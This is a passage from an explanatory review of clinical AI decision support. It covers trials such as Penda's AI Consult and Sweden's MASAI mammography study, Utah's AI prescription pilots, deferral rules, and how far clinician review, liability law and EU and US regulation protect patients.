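Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.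 Family physicians who did not know the group assignments decided which events counted.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal probably occurred because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the AI, while at another only 90 of 675 did. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial found no significant change, and its results rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

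Physicians again rated the records more highly when the clinician had AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. Part of the difference may be because clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record.

Most specific measures of care did not change. Among feverish patients, 42% got correct antibiotic treatment with AI Consult and 46% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Treatment for malaria, high blood pressure and malnutrition also did not differ significantly. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while running the LLM cost 4 cents. However, the researchers chose that comparison after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. Patients were equally satisfied, and the median visit lasted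 11 minutes in both groups.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%.

The panel found 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases. Even if all 232 were unjustified, clinicians followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. Most of the problem must therefore be partial acceptance, such as correcting a dose but not ordering the missing test. As with the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study, it might help to list each recommended action separately so that clinicians can accept or reject each one.

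The review covers the alerts the AI raised, so it can't show how often AI Consult stayed green when it should have warned. There were six deaths and 27 hospital admissions during the study, and the panel linked none of them to the AI. With so few events, a rare but serious harm could have gone unnoticed. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

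The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult, but had no part in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. The trial was less independent of Penda, because Korom and Kiptinness, who led the earlier study, also co-authored this one and hold stock options in Penda.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Korom's figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of these errors evidently do little harm within two weeks, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. If treatment errors cause half of the failures, or 10 per 1,000 patients, and AI Consult prevents 13% of those, there would be 1.3 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range. Detecting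 a difference that small would take about 176,000 patients in each group, and more after allowing for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results.

The trial's results may also understate what AI Consult can do. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult shortly before. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the AI, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If they kept those habits, the two groups would have differed less. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas treatment in the earlier study improved mostly after Penda started coaching.

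### Choosing and combining designs

The gains from these studies can't be ranked, because each used a different baseline. Everett's clinicians gained 7 to 10 points over working without AI. Liu and Wu's dynamic group gained 12.5 points over physicians who had the same AI without the cues. Qazi's warnings added 7.6 points when half of the advice was wrong, and would add less where errors are rare. A fair comparison would use the same LLM and cases in every group, make wrong advice about as common as it is in practice, and measure how long each design takes.

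A hospital can also combine designs. For the woman with chest pain, the doctor and the AI could each record a judgment without seeing the other's, and the doctor could be prompted to explain any disagreement before discharging her. If both had cleared her based on the same early blood test, neither step would help, but a background check for the missing second troponin test would.

That check doesn't need an LLM, since a fixed rule can require the test. Penda used simple rules like this before it had AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other improvements made at the same time. The rules covered only some common conditions, so Penda turned to an LLM for the rest. Where a rule is enough, it is cheaper and more predictable than an LLM, and its answer doesn't shift toward the doctor's.

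## Workflows that divide cases between clinician and AI

Having a clinician and an AI system both judge every case may improve decisions but saves little of the clinician's time. A hospital short of staff may prefer to leave some cases to the AI so that clinicians can concentrate on the rest. It can also vary how many clinicians look at each case. Both approaches depend on identifying, before anyone knows the answer, the cases that can safely get less human attention.

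### When the AI should decide

A deferral rule determines when the AI passes a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. Ideally, the AI decides a case only when the expected harm from its decision is lower than the expected harm from the clinician's decision plus the cost of the clinician's time. Expected harm is the chance of each possible mistake multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all possible mistakes.

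In an invented example, a missed heart attack counts as 100 units of harm and an unnecessary blood test as 1. The AI estimates the chance *p* that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. If it decides the case, it sends the patient home, so its expected harm is 100*p*. A doctor would miss 20% of heart attacks and order an unnecessary test for 10% of the other patients, so the expected harm from the doctor's errors is 20*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Using the doctor's time adds 0.2 units of harm because someone else has to wait longer.

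| Chance of a heart attack | Harm if the AI decides | Harm if the doctor decides, plus time | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.32 | AI |
| 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.36 | AI |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.50 | Doctor |
| 5% | 5.00 | 1.30 | Doctor |

The two options are equally good when the chance is about 0.37%. If the department is overwhelmed and the penalty for using the doctor's time is 0.6 units, this threshold rises to 0.87%, so the AI sends home patients whom a doctor would have seen on a quieter day.

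To apply the rule, a hospital has to know how often the AI is wrong about patients like this one, and how often its doctors are. Few hospitals have measured their doctors' error rate, and it may change once doctors see only the harder cases. The hospital also has to decide how many unnecessary tests are as bad as one missed heart attack, which is a value judgment that data can't settle.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presented an early method for learning from data which cases the AI should decide and which should go to a clinician. The system, CoDoC, learns from past cases that include an AI's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It identifies the scores at which the AI was more reliable than the clinicians, and lets the AI decide new cases with those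 scores. On archived British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the study used old cases, it could not test whether clinicians would behave differently when working with the system.

The rule fails when the AI's estimate is badly wrong and nothing reveals the error. Suppose a woman who gave birth last week has chest pain from a tear in the wall of a heart artery. The AI was trained mostly on older patients with clogged arteries, and it estimates her chance of a heart attack at 0.1% when the true chance for someone like her is 5%. The rule compares 0.10 with 0.32 and sends her home, although the correct comparison is 5.00 with 1.30. CoDoC would not help her, because it uses only the score and would treat her like every earlier patient with the same score.

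A hospital can reduce this risk with fixed exclusions, such as sending recently pregnant women to a doctor whatever the score. Exclusions cover only the dangers people anticipated, so clinicians should also check a random sample of the cases the AI decided.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) divided cases more cautiously, using AI to choose how many radiologists read each mammogram. Swedish breast screening normally uses two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also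 marked suspicious findings on the images.

If one mammogram in ten gets a score of 10 and is read twice, while the rest are read once, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the interval cancer totals come from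 Lund University.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, here saving radiologists' time. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the standard one. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the interval's upper limit was below 1.20.

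It passed narrowly. By a rough calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance, since the same interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Even the upper limit would mean only about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). If the interval cancers are the ones that screening missed, the published figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. This difference of about 76 is in line with the 29% increase that Lund University reports, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, which may or may not have been too late to matter. Others might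 never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial's two years of follow-up can't show how many there were of each.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so if the AI wrongly gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. If the AI alone had cleared all mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, radiologists would have needed only 0.2 readings per woman, but a cancer with a low score would have gone undetected until it caused symptoms or the next screening round found it. MASAI did not test that arrangement, so its result is not evidence that the arrangement would be safe.

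The British eye-tracking study found that radiologists look less carefully where the AI has marked nothing, so the remaining reader is also an imperfect safeguard. MASAI's results were good even with any such effect included, but they come from one AI product with one threshold, used by Swedish radiologists. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening. A region that changes the software or moves the threshold to save more readings would need to monitor its own interval cancers.

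### Interviews by an AI, decisions by a doctor

A doctor and an AI system can also divide the work within a case. The AI system interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, and the doctor later approves or changes them. Researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the doctor doesn't have to be present during the interview.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested such a workflow with g-AMIE, a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. g-AMIE could take a history but had to leave all individual medical advice to a supervising primary care physician. A randomised study of simulated text consultations compared it with two groups who took histories under the same restriction, one of primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. g-AMIE outperformed both groups, and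 the supervising physicians strongly preferred its consultations.

The study's evidence for replacing the doctor's interview is weaker than it sounds, because doctors normally explain and advise as they go, but those in the study had to work in a way designed for an AI. A fairer comparison would include doctors who consult as usual. The patients were also simulated, and real patients may be confused, leave out embarrassing symptoms or type very little.

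Asynchronous oversight reduces the cost that the deferral rule assigns to the doctor's time, without giving the AI the final decision. How much protection the doctor's approval adds depends on how thoroughly the doctor reviews the draft. Some figures from real patients come from Utah, where doctors have been approving an AI system's work on a much narrower task.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets the state suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time. Under a sandbox agreement, a chatbot from the company Doctronic began handling prescription renewals in January 2026. Perrone (2026) describes the system in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription or transfer the patient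 to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Many headlines described this as AI prescribing by itself, but the agreement starts with a phase in which a doctor must authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still doing so seven months after the launch. It also gives results for the first five months, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

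| AI's recommendation | Doctors' judgment | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | Only a second doctor agreed | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Appropriate | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or 97% counting those that only the second doctor agreed with. But the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this procedure could only raise the AI's score. A second look at a sample of the 655 might have raised new objections. The study was also small, and the doctors work for Doctronic. They judged mostly from information the AI had gathered, so they could miss anything it had failed to ask about.

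An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to report both, and the two rates are about equal according to slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board. The state has also commissioned an independent evaluation. Its page on the Doctronic agreement, written about three months into the pilot, lists no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system.

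Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many of its referrals were overly cautious. A looser threshold would probably also approve some requests that needed a doctor's review.

In the next phase, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally advance to this phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of drugs and the office's approval. Accounts of the later checks differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a review of 10% of cases, while Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes doctors reviewing every renewal afterwards for 1,000 patients. The agreement was due to run until October 2026, and the office could choose to extend it.

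A newer pilot goes further by letting an AI issue first prescriptions. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatment after grading the acne from pictures of the patient's face. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and review those for the next 400 weekly, after they have gone out. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that, for the pilot to advance, physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a patient whom the rules exclude from the drug.

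A deferral rule needs fixed exclusions, called hard stops, which for Nolla include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. Catching every patient who should trigger a hard stop proves little if few such patients apply. If 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The state could learn much more by testing the app on several hundred invented patients with known exclusions before any real patients use it.

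### Whether low-risk cases need a clinician

Clinicians' time is scarce, and a patient who can't get an appointment may go without treatment. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. The 30% is a company's figure, and it seems to include people who can't afford their medicine, whom faster renewals won't help much. Still, a gap in treatment for high blood pressure also does harm, and a fair comparison has to count that harm against the part of the rule that sends cases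 to a doctor.

Prescription renewals by a chatbot should also be compared with the renewals doctors make in practice. A busy doctor may approve one after barely looking at the record, while a chatbot can ask every patient about side effects and check every drug for interactions.

Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, objects that patients' health can change between prescriptions. He told Perrone that he often finds a different medical history after six months, and that Doctronic's list of 190 drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A patient who doesn't know that dark stools can mean bleeding may not mention them to a chatbot. Access to the patient's health record would help if another doctor had already noticed the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)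 considered whether to require that access. Mello argues in a commentary, summarised in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, that a renewal visit is also a chance for preventive care.

Eleven members of Smith's board called on the state to halt the pilot. The state refused, but later removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. This suggests the original list was riskier than its designers thought. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, attributes such opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors and the companies both have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show that Smith is wrong about ulcers.

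The argument for removing the clinician is much stronger for Nolla's acne creams than for blood thinners, even though Nolla's AI starts new treatment and Doctronic's only continues it. A wrong cream will mostly cause redness or peeling, and the patient can see this and stop using it. Stomach bleeding from a blood thinner may go unnoticed until it is an emergency. Whether a prescription is routine is a poor guide to its risk, which depends on how bad the worst likely mistake is and whether anyone would notice it in time.

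Even rare mistakes add up when one system handles everyone. An AI system that is wrong about a drug endangers all its users until someone discovers the error, whereas a doctor who is wrong about it endangers only their own patients. Monthly spot checks may take a long time to catch the error. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is seriously wrong, a 10% sample will include such an error about once every ten months. Utah also requires the companies that run its diagnosis and treatment pilots to report severe adverse events within 24 hours and return to full human review, but these requirements help only if someone connects the event to the prescription.

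Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. At the time, Doctronic had published only one study, in which its own scientists reported that the AI matched doctors' diagnoses in 80% of 500 consultations. The 250 reviewed prescriptions per drug group are better evidence, but even if none had a serious error, that would still be compatible with serious errors in up to 1.2% of renewals.

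A randomised trial like MASAI could compare prescription renewals by the AI alone with renewals by doctors, and count hospital admissions and gaps in treatment. If 1% of patients have a serious problem within three months, ruling out a 20% increase in that rate would take about 39,000 patients in each group. That is a lot for one company in one state, but it is fewer than MASAI enrolled, and a company that hopes to renew prescriptions nationwide would have enough patients.

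## What a clinician's review of AI output can and cannot ensure

Utah's pilots begin with doctors checking every prescription, on the assumption that this protects patients until the AI has proved reliable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone acts on it, as David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop*. How much this protects patients depends on what the clinician can realistically do during the check.

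### Review and signing off

A review is meaningful if the clinician has a fair chance of noticing that the AI is wrong and can then act on it. When software labels a woman with chest pain "low risk", her doctor needs time to examine her and independent information, such as the ECG tracing itself and the patient's own account of the pain. Someone who sees only the label and the AI's summary can check little more than whether the two agree. The doctor also needs to know that one early troponin test can't rule out a heart attack, and where this software tends to fail. The doctor must have the authority to order a second test despite the label, and refusing the AI's advice must carry no penalty, such as a form that only dissenters have to fill in or a manager's complaint about slow discharges.

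Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists similar requirements: time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The ability to intervene depends partly on timing, since clinicians at Penda found it awkward to take back a plan they had already explained.

Meeting one condition for effective review well doesn't make up for failing to meet another. A senior cardiologist who has full authority but only 20 seconds per case will miss much of what a junior doctor with ten minutes would find.

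A clinician can sign off on AI output even when none of the conditions for a careful review holds. The signature looks the same in the record either way, so a hospital that wants to know whether reviews are careful has to look at how long clinicians spend, which results they open and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The difference can also matter in law. European data protection rules apply special safeguards to decisions based solely on automated processing, and Britain's data regulator suggests that a decision still falls in that category if a clinician merely rubber-stamps the AI's recommendation.

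### Why keep a clinician

The strongest reason for clinician review is that the clinician meets the patient. A patient may be too frightened of an operation to go through with it, or may care more about staying alert than about living longer, and this is often missing from the record. Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, argues that clinicians remain essential for discussing uncertain outcomes and obtaining consent. Patients can also question the clinician, who has to answer for the decision. Most seem to want this oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered a specialist's oversight of AI in endoscopy necessary. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, calls clinician review the best way to keep patients safe.

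Contact with the patient is a good reason to involve a clinician in the decision, but a doctor approving a queue of AI reports from an office has no such contact. Holding clinicians accountable doesn't by itself ensure that they catch errors. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to their accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a literature review, warns that clinician responsibility can become a default legal position that doesn't prevent predictable failures.

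Rattan himself thinks the case for review may weaken as AI improves, because clinicians could introduce errors into an otherwise reliable system. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can already outperform people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but also that these tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

### The objection from the *BMJ*

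Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in May 2026, object that review makes doctors responsible for a safety problem that developers should be responsible for. In their example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees an apparently harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient. If the AI is right, the delay will have harmed the patient, and the doctor may be liable.

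They generally argue that doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, and can't see how a "black box" algorithm reached its answer. Expecting doctors to detect its errors reliably as well makes them the final guarantors of a product they did not build. Nicholson Price, a law professor, reaches a similar view in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). According to Michigan Law, he finds that clinicians are often unavailable for this role, ineffective in it, or both. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight more symbolic than protective. They add that a single reviewer may not see harms that fall on particular groups of patients.

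The thyroid dilemma would be much the same if the suspicious reading came from a colleague, though a colleague could at least explain the reading and share the blame. A check can also be worth having even if it isn't a failsafe. If reviewers stop half of an AI system's dangerous errors, it would be a mistake to remove the reviewers for missing the other half, unless something better replaces them.

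The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight roles in the short term, with training and support. In the long term, he wants them to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work with little clinician oversight. The long-term approach would be harder on developers, who could no longer count on a doctor to catch what their own testing missed. It would also suit places with too few doctors for constant review.

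The *BMJ* argument is convincing about who should be responsible for faulty software, but it doesn't show that review fails to protect patients. Whether review protects them depends on how many errors reviewers remove and how many they add.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

In an invented example, an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and clinicians review them all. They correct 60% of its errors but also override 3% of its correct outputs.

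| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 300 | 120 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override | 285 | 294 |
| Errors after review | 485 | 374 |

The same reviewers slightly reduce the poorer AI's errors but nearly double the better one's. With the poorer AI, reviewing 10,000 cases at two minutes each takes about 333 hours and avoids 15 errors, or about 22 hours per error avoided.

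Review reduces the number of errors only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override, then *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, so *e* must exceed *w* / (*c* + *w*). With *c* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.03, that threshold is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%.

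When an AI system is accurate, reviewers' wrong overrides matter more than the errors they miss. If a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, reviewers who catch all 200 but wrongly override 3% of the correct outputs would leave 294 errors, more than if there had been no review. Reviewers who catch only 60% of the errors but wrongly override just 1% of the correct outputs would leave 178, so their review would help.

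Both rates can change. AHRQ's warning about lapsing vigilance implies that *c* will fall as the AI improves, and *w* may fall too, because less attentive reviewers may override fewer outputs of any kind. If *c* dropped to 30% and *w* to 1%, there would be 238 errors with the better AI, still more than with no review.

The CORA study of questions about skin disease allows the same calculation with real physicians. Their final answer was right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34%), and wrong in 67 of the 644 where CORA was right (10%). At those rates, their involvement would reduce errors only if CORA were wrong more than 24% of the time, but it was wrong 12.5% of the time. However, those physicians had only a written question, and a doctor who can examine the patient should correct more of the AI's errors and introduce fewer new ones.

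Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose, as in the earlier deferral example, that a missed heart attack counts as 100 units of harm and an unnecessary blood test as 1. If all the better AI's errors are missed heart attacks, and reviewers who wrongly override it always order unnecessary tests, review raises the number of errors from 200 to 374 but cuts the harm from 20,000 units to 8,294. If all the poorer AI's errors are unnecessary tests, and reviewers who wrongly override it always send home patients who are having heart attacks, review cuts the number of errors from 500 to 485 but raises the harm from 500 units to 28,700.

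Both cases are extreme, but they suggest a practical rule. A hospital could let any doctor order an extra test against the AI's advice, but require a second doctor to agree before anyone dismisses an alarm for a dangerous condition. With the better AI in the example, review is worthwhile whenever the average error it corrects is at least 2.5 times as harmful as the average error it adds.

### What clinicians in Shared CAIRE preferred

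A tool that gives no recommendation leaves the clinician nothing to override. The British project Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) compared this option with others, and Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report the results in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*. The project recruited 21 clinicians in diabetes care and obstetrics. Each held three mock consultations with actors, about starting insulin or having a Caesarean section, using three of six arrangements:

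| Arrangement | What the clinician receives |
|---|---|
| No AI | The ordinary patient record |
| Recommendation | A treatment recommendation to accept or replace |
| Information | Relevant facts and risk figures, with no recommendation |
| Recommendation with information | Both of these |
| AI consultation for approval | A decision that the AI has already agreed with the patient |
| AI consultation before the visit | A transcript of the AI's conversation with the patient, with recommendations and context |

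The AI was a mock-up whose output the researchers had written in advance. In each specialty, its recommendation matched clinical guidance in one scenario, contradicted it in another, and oversimplified an ambiguous case in the third.

Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having risk figures to show the patient, but complained that recommendations made complicated cases look clear-cut. In one scenario, the AI did not take into account a woman's traumatic previous birth, which was the reason she wanted a Caesarean. Some clinicians found the transcripts too long to search through. When clinicians could simply approve what the AI and the patient had agreed, every one of them asked to see the patient anyway, so this arrangement saved no consultations.

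Recommendations also made some clinicians doubt themselves. One obstetrician saw that the AI favoured a vaginal birth and kept wondering whether they were wrong. Lawton and colleagues call it "algorithmic deference" when a clinician follows a recommendation despite believing another option is better. They worry most about doctors who do this to protect themselves from blame. Training in how to spot AI errors wouldn't help these doctors because, unlike clinicians with automation bias, they may have weighed the evidence correctly.

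Lawton and colleagues conclude that AI tools should only provide information, at least until the law on liability changes, but their study is weak support for this. Its 63 consultations were split among six arrangements, so clinicians tried each one only about ten times. Two of the three recommendations in each specialty were deliberately wrong or oversimplified, which would make clinicians less likely to favour recommendations. Clinicians' preferences are also poor evidence of accuracy. Outside clinicians who read the transcripts agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but Lawton and colleagues report this figure only for all the arrangements combined, so it can't show whether providing information alone led to better decisions.

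Information can also steer a clinician, because someone must choose which risks to display. A strict reading of the advice would rule out most of what doctors now ask LLMs for.

### Who is liable

All the clinicians in Shared CAIRE expected to be liable if a patient came to harm, and Lawton and colleagues think this is correct under British law. Under the Bolam test, British courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Whether the doctor followed or overrode an AI recommendation does not by itself determine negligence.

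If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI system, the developer may share the fault. But Britain's product liability law implements a 1985 European directive and fits AI poorly, so an injured patient is unlikely to win a claim against the developer. The EU has since reformed the directive, but the reforms don't apply in Britain. Lawton and colleagues call the doctor a "liability sink", who absorbs liability as a heat sink in a computer absorbs heat.

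If a doctor overrides good advice, the recommendation is in the record, and a lawyer will ask why the doctor rejected it. A doctor who overrides bad advice gets no matching reward, because the harm never happens and nobody hears about it. The law may therefore push doctors towards accepting whatever the AI recommends, which is the penalty for refusing that meaningful review is supposed to exclude. (NHS hospitals normally pay negligence claims against their staff, so a hospital doctor mostly risks their reputation and their licence to practise.)

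Several proposals would spread responsibility beyond the clinician. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would make developers responsible for documenting limitations and validating updates, hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output for their patient. This gives each duty to someone who can carry it out, since a doctor can't inspect the training data or notice a gradual decline in the system's performance across thousands of patients. The *Lancet* viewpoint proposes shifting liability towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals to think carefully before buying a system that makes recommendations unless product liability covers its errors or the company agrees to share the losses.

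Doctors might check AI output less carefully if they know that the company that makes the software will pay for its errors. But they could still lose their licences, and the company would have a reason to fix the errors for every hospital at once.

### What European and American rules ask for

The main European rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that each facility must assign qualified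 staff to supervise every high-risk system.

Article 14 covers competence and authority, but it doesn't mention the reviewer's time or protect anyone who refuses the AI's advice. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Vicente and Matute's last experiment with warnings suggests that awareness of the bias is also weak protection on its own.

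None of this binds hospitals or developers yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including the triage of emergency patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, and the law firm CMS confirms that this later date covers medical devices.

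Article 14 may never apply to those devices in its present form. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry asked for a single set of rules under existing device law and did not get it. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a separate proposal, made by the European Commission in December 2025, that would remove medical devices from the high-risk requirements. The Commission could still add specific rules later.

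Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA explains how it applies these conditions. It also says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

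For exempt software, the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to this shift. The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice, rather than whether they do, and a clinician with 30 patients waiting may never open the explanation. Reading the explanation doesn't guarantee a good review either, since physicians in the CORA study barely distinguished right advice from wrong when they thought a citation supported it.

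## Building and maintaining the case that shared care is safe

A hospital that lets an LLM advise on chest pain relies on several protections, including a doctor's review. Before patients depend on this arrangement, someone should have to explain why the protections are enough together and what evidence supports each one. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

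### Claim, argument and evidence

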